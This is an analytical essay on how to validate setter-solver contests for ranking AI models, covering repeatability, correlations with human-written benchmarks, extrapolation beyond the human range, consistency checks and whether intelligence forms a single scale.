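Even a contest without loopholes might measure the wrong thing. Researchers usually check whether a new test gives the same scores when repeated, whether those scores predict anything outside the test, and whether the test measures the ability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. A test can pass one check and fail another. For example, spelling test scores are repeatable and may well predict pupils' history marks, but a spelling test doesn't measure knowledge of history.

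### Repeating the contest

Repeatability is the easiest property to check, because it needs no answer key. Henniger and Poesia ran The Token Games as three separate tournaments, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.95 with each other. The combined reliability of the three is (3 × 0.95)/(1 + 2 × 0.95), or 0.98, by a standard formula for pooling repeated measurements. Luck in the duels therefore explains almost none of the disagreement between this ranking and other tests.

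Much of this stability comes from the models at the top and bottom of the table. GPT-4o got the same result in all three duels in 97% of its pairings, mostly because it nearly always lost. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had many opponents of similar strength, the figure was 44%. When Henniger and Poesia resampled the duels at random and refitted the ratings, the same three models took the top three places only 61% of the time. The tournaments used the same prompts and rules, so they can't show whether different wording would change the ranking.

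The ratings that Marro and colleagues fitted also predicted 92.2% of results on new questions, compared with 64.6% for always predicting that the solver wins. The predicted probabilities were accurate too, with an average Brier loss of 0.061 against 0.229.

That baseline is easy to beat when the contestants range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, since anyone who knew which models were strong could do better than 64.6%. The new questions also came from the same setters and went to the same solvers under the same rules. If the contest rewarded clear writing instead of mathematics, the models that write clearly would keep winning on new questions, and the ratings would predict those wins just as well.

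### Agreement with tests that people wrote

Henniger and Poesia, Marro and colleagues, and Han and colleagues each compared their rankings with those from ordinary benchmarks as outside evidence. The table gives the rank correlations, which are based on overall ratings for The Token Games and SepaRank and on solver ratings for Critique-Resilient Benchmarking.

| Contest | Outside test | Models compared | Rank correlation |
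|---|---|---|---|
| The Token Games | ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 13 | 0.84 |
| The Token Games | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 17 | 0.77 |
| The Token Games | TextQuests (text adventure games) | 14 | 0.77 |
| The Token Games | SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) | 14 | 0.72 |
| The Token Games | Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 0.69 |
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | AIME 2025 (mathematics competition) | 8 | 0.85 |
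| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | BRUMO 2025 (mathematics competition) | 8 | 0.83 |
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | HMMT 2025 (mathematics competition) | 8 | 0.82 |
| SepaRank | Average of several benchmarks | up to 11 | 0.94 |
| SepaRank | Humanity's Last Exam | up to 11 | 0.90 |
| SepaRank | AIME | up to 11 | 0.70 |
| SepaRank | GSM-Symbolic (school arithmetic) | up to 11 | 0.61 |

All the correlations are positive and most are high, but they are based on few models. The 95% interval for the correlation between The Token Games and Humanity's Last Exam runs from 0.26 to 0.91. Henniger and Poesia tested 15 correlations, comparing each of five benchmarks with three ratings, one for whole duels, one for setting and one for solving. They write that all 15 remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but by their figures five do not (two with Humanity's Last Exam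 and three with SWE-Bench Pro). All 15 remain significant after a milder correction.

Marro and colleagues report narrower intervals, such as 0.74 to 0.95 for AIME. They calculated these by resampling question topics, which leaves out the uncertainty from comparing only eight models. An interval that allowed for that uncertainty would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.97.

There is also some evidence of a test's construct validity if its scores correlate more strongly with tests of the same ability than with tests of a different one. The Token Games uses code, so it might measure programming skill instead of reasoning. Henniger and Poesia reply that 85% of the puzzles have at least one label for mathematics, cryptography or self-reference. They add that success as a setter has a correlation of 0.90 with ARC-AGI, which needs no programming, and only 0.57 with SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of programming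 tasks.

This is a fair argument about setting, though with 13 or 14 models part of the gap could be chance. It doesn't work for solving, because the share of rounds that models won as solvers correlates at 0.80 with both benchmarks. Solving might therefore depend on either ability.

### How weak models raise a correlation

A correlation depends heavily on which models a researcher includes. The table shows eight of the entrants in The Token Games with their scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

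| Entrant | Rating in The Token Games | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1,746 | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,445 | 43.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,337 | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,311 | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,280 | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,238 | 21.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 746 | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | 135 | 2.7% |

Among the five highest-rated models, the rank correlation is only 0.10. GPT-5.4 ranks first by rating but fourth on the exam, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks fourth by rating but first on the exam. Both tests rank the other three models below these five and in the same order. Including them raises the correlation to 0.79 without improving agreement on the top five.

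Five models are too few to show that the two tests conflict, and models of similar ability are hard to rank with any test. No single weak model explains the published correlations. Leaving out GPT-4o lowers the correlation with GPQA Diamond only from 0.77 to 0.72. But the high correlations mostly reflect large differences in ability, and evaluators need help detecting small ones.

The problem is worse in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, which included four strong models and four clearly weaker ones. If an outside test ranked the weaker four in the same order as the contest and placed the strong four above them in random order, the correlation would still average 0.88, higher than any of the three that Marro and colleagues found. Their figures are good evidence that the contest can distinguish GPT-3.5 from GPT-5.2, but almost no evidence that it ranks the best models correctly.

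### The circularity problem

GPT-5.4 won The Token Games by 301 points, but it doesn't come first on any of the five outside benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 beats it on four of them. The contest may have measured a talent for inventing hard problems, or it may have rewarded something less interesting, such as GPT-5.4's long reasoning or its preference for puzzles about hashing. The benchmarks can't show which, because none of them requires a model to invent a problem.

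Henniger and Poesia see the wide spread among their contest's leaders as an advantage. The top five entrants cover 29% of the full range of ratings, compared with 16% of the range of scores on Humanity's Last Exam and 7% on GPQA Diamond. Most of that spread comes from GPT-5.4's lead, and the next four entrants cover only 10%. A wide spread also doesn't show that the entrants are ranked correctly.

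Comparing a contest's ranking of AI systems with the ranking from human-written benchmarks can only partly validate the contest. Moderate agreement is a reasonable sign that the contest isn't measuring nonsense, but it can't show that the contest is right where the rankings differ. Someone has to decide which ranking is right in those cases, and the designers can't simply trust the benchmarks, because they built the contest to replace them. If the rankings agreed perfectly, the contest's only advantage would be its lower price.

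Validation becomes harder above the human range, because all the outside tests consist of questions that people could write and check. A mercury thermometer can agree perfectly with a reference between 0°C and 100°C and still be useless at 400°C, because mercury boils at 357°C. A contest may similarly stop working beyond some level of ability, for example where its adjudicators can no longer follow the evidence.

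Older methods avoided the problem by relying on people. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) rates a question by how much more likely a skilled person is than a computer to answer it correctly. It treats disagreement among experts as a sign that the question is badly written. Once experts fail to answer correctly, neither measure can distinguish a hard question from a badly written one.

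### Calibrating on weaker systems

One approach is to test a contest where people can still check the answers, then assume that it keeps working where they can't. The experiments with weak adjudicators in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking and with weak setters in SKATE both take this approach.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests such extrapolation more directly, because its method of comparing correct solutions uses older models to predict the abilities of newer ones. In all four fields tested, the prediction errors didn't noticeably grow as new models moved further beyond the best of the old ones.

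The first reasoning models were the exception. In mathematics, the method underestimated the ability of all five it was tried on, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On a Rasch scale, even 2.1 units would mean underestimating a model's odds of success by a factor of eight. The average squared error was 6.20 for these five and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judge roughly halved the error, so the extra text was only part of the cause.

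Extrapolation thus worked when new models were better versions of their predecessors, but failed when they worked differently. The researchers could detect the failure only because they had harder tasks with known answers. Someone evaluating systems beyond the human range would have received the same low estimates, without such tasks to show that they were wrong.

In *Measuring Above-Human Intelligence*, Romero (2026) proposes anchoring the scale to people instead of older models. A task's difficulty would depend on the share of the world's population that could do it, which Romero estimates by extrapolating from sources such as international school tests. This would give scores a clear meaning, but the scale ends at tasks that only one living person can do.

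### Answers that become known later

A setter can also ask about something nobody knows yet, such as next month's rainfall or the result of an experiment still under way. The answer is determined by what later happens, so neither the setter nor a judge has to know it, and the setter can't commit to a false one. The questions can't have leaked into anyone's training data either.

The main drawback of testing a model on forecasts is the delay. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that measuring a model's forecasting accuracy means waiting for the events. That is too slow for a decision about whether to release a new model.

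Chance also makes good forecasters hard to tell apart. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% probability, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 80%. The first has the better expected Brier loss, but only by 0.01, and an evaluator would need about 320 independent events for that difference to reach the usual 95% significance level. Even the first forecaster, who gives the true probability every time, has an expected loss of 0.21 per event. No forecaster can expect to do better than that, so the scores of able forecasters cluster near this limit.

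Forecast accuracy is a sound independent check on a contest in forecasting but a weak one on a contest in mathematics, because a model could excel at proofs and still misjudge elections.

### Open problems as an outside standard

For mathematics, evaluators can check whether a contest's ratings predict success on problems that no one has solved, with Lean checking the proofs. People have tried these problems and failed, so solving them is direct evidence of ability beyond the human range. Henniger and Poesia, Marro and colleagues, and Han and colleagues all made comparisons with outside tests, but none of those tests used open problems.

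Existing results would allow only a limited comparison with a contest's rankings. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems on 68 conjectures, and only GPT-6 Astra solved any. If the same five systems entered a contest, these results could confirm only that Astra belongs in first place, and a contest that ranked the systems at random would put it there one time in five.

A useful comparison requires many problems and systems that can solve some of them. If one system can solve 10% and another 5%, an evaluator would need to give each about 210 problems to detect the difference reliably. At the $300 per problem that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed, this would cost up to about $63,000 per system. That is affordable, but the evaluator would need a list three times as long as theirs, and each problem would have to be permanently removed once solved.

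Open problems are a biased sample of mathematics. Experts have tried and failed to solve some of them for decades, while others are open because few people have tried them. Success may also depend on knowing a forgotten paper or searching through many cases, which a setter-solver contest may not reward. A low correlation between contest results and success on open problems could therefore mean that the contest is a poor test, or that solving open problems takes a different mix of abilities.

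### Catching contradictory answers

Some mistakes can be found without an answer key. In an example by Fluri and colleagues, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. The team can't win without getting through the group stage, so the model should give it at least a 50% chance of doing that. If the model gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though nobody can tell which.

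The general method is to find questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then check whether the model's answers are related in that way. Fluri and colleagues applied it to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. Leela rates each position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. In an endgame without pawns, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win, so the rating should stay the same.

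Across 200,000 artificial positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The researchers also checked whether Leela's rating held steady after it played its own recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to zero because White could now force checkmate.

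Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Consistency therefore rose with playing strength, and the evaluators could measure it without understanding the moves. A program that searched for failures found up to nine times more than random sampling did.

Passing such checks proves very little, though. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass them all, and a forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance would never break the rule about Argentina. A model can also hold a consistent set of false beliefs. Contradictions do give a lower limit on the error rate. If 10% of non-overlapping pairs of answers conflict, at least 5% of the answers are wrong. The count of contradictory answers in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking gives the same kind of limit.

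A contest could reward setters for finding such conflicts. The setter would score whenever the solver's answers broke a rule that a program or person could check, so nobody would need to know the right answers. The solver would need a separate reward for giving informative answers. Otherwise, it could avoid conflicts by always answering 50%.

### Is there a single scale?

Comparing a contest with an average of benchmarks makes most sense if the benchmarks all measure one underlying ability. Han and colleagues take this idea from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which he attributed to a common factor, general intelligence or g.

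To apply this to AI models, Han and colleagues approximate each benchmark score as the benchmark's weight multiplied by a number for the model, which they treat as its general ability. With 13 benchmarks, this number correlated at 0.95 with the models' SepaRank scores from the run that let them reason at length. No other benchmark correlated more strongly with it, though MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, also reached 0.95. Humanity's Last Exam reached 0.79.

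A common factor in models' scores is weaker evidence for one underlying ability than it appears. Among children of different ages, vocabulary and shoe size are correlated because both increase as children grow. Newer and larger models likewise tend to be better at most things because their developers improved many abilities at once, so a common factor would appear in their scores even if the abilities were separate. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to compare models of similar size and date and see whether those good at one task were also good at others.

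Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no single scale of general intelligence. They define it as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To turn this into one number, someone has to list and weight the goals and environments. A different list with different weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different result.

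In Game Arena, for example, Gemini 3 Pro finished far ahead of GPT-5.2 at chess and far behind it at poker. Which model is better at games overall depends on the weight given to each game, and the results don't determine those weights.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion when they give an AI system a test that works for humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that IQ puzzles may be a fair guide to some wider abilities in people, but that this correlation holds within the human species. A language model can score above the human average without having the abilities that usually go with such a score in a person. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) similarly argues that researchers shouldn't use the same instruments for a crow, a child and a language model.

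The argument against a single scale is convincing, but it doesn't rule out all rankings. If one model beats another at every task, it ranks higher under any set of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that a single number loses more information when the abilities are more weakly correlated, and researchers can measure those correlations. Where they are as low as those between the games in Game Arena, a contest should publish a rating for each field instead of one total.

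They also expect even very capable AI systems to fail at some tasks that look easy to people, and they compare these failures to human optical illusions. In a setter-solver test, a setter rewarded for stumping its opponent has an incentive to search for such failures. A solver that loses this way has a real weakness, as KataGo does, and anyone deciding whether to rely on the solver should know about it. But the loss is poor evidence that the solver's abilities are low in general.

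Others have tried to replace human standards with mathematical ones. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues criticise the general-factor view as centred on people and prone to circular reasoning. Their test gives models sequences of digits to continue or to reproduce with a formula or program. A program much shorter than the sequence it generates must use a pattern in the digits rather than simply print them. The shortest possible program therefore sets a target that doesn't depend on what people can do.

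No algorithm can find that shortest program in every case, so Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues estimate it for short sequences by running a very large set of small programs. They also report that a system built on the same mathematical principles as their test outperformed specialised prediction models in a simplified example. This is unsurprising given the shared principles, and it shows that a mathematical standard can be circular too. Someone still has to show that compressing sequences correlates with the abilities people care about, and the researchers say that it doesn't capture all of human cognition.

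### When checkable tasks give a misleading picture

The most reliable contests use tasks that a program can check, and those tasks may not represent the ones it can't. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

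This is compatible with rapid progress in proving theorems. A program can check a proof, so a developer can train a model on millions of attempts, and the model can keep trying until one succeeds. No program can similarly check whether a question is worth asking or whether an experiment supports its conclusion. If training mainly improves performance on tasks that programs can check, a contest made of such tasks will increasingly overstate what models can do elsewhere, even while its ratings stay repeatable and predict results on similar tasks.

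Experts can still judge research papers, so evaluators could measure this gap directly by comparing contest ratings with reviewers' verdicts. For now, a run of rejections doesn't show which models are better. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with better models. The comparison will become informative once reviewers accept some papers and reject others, and remain so as long as they can tell good papers from bad ones.
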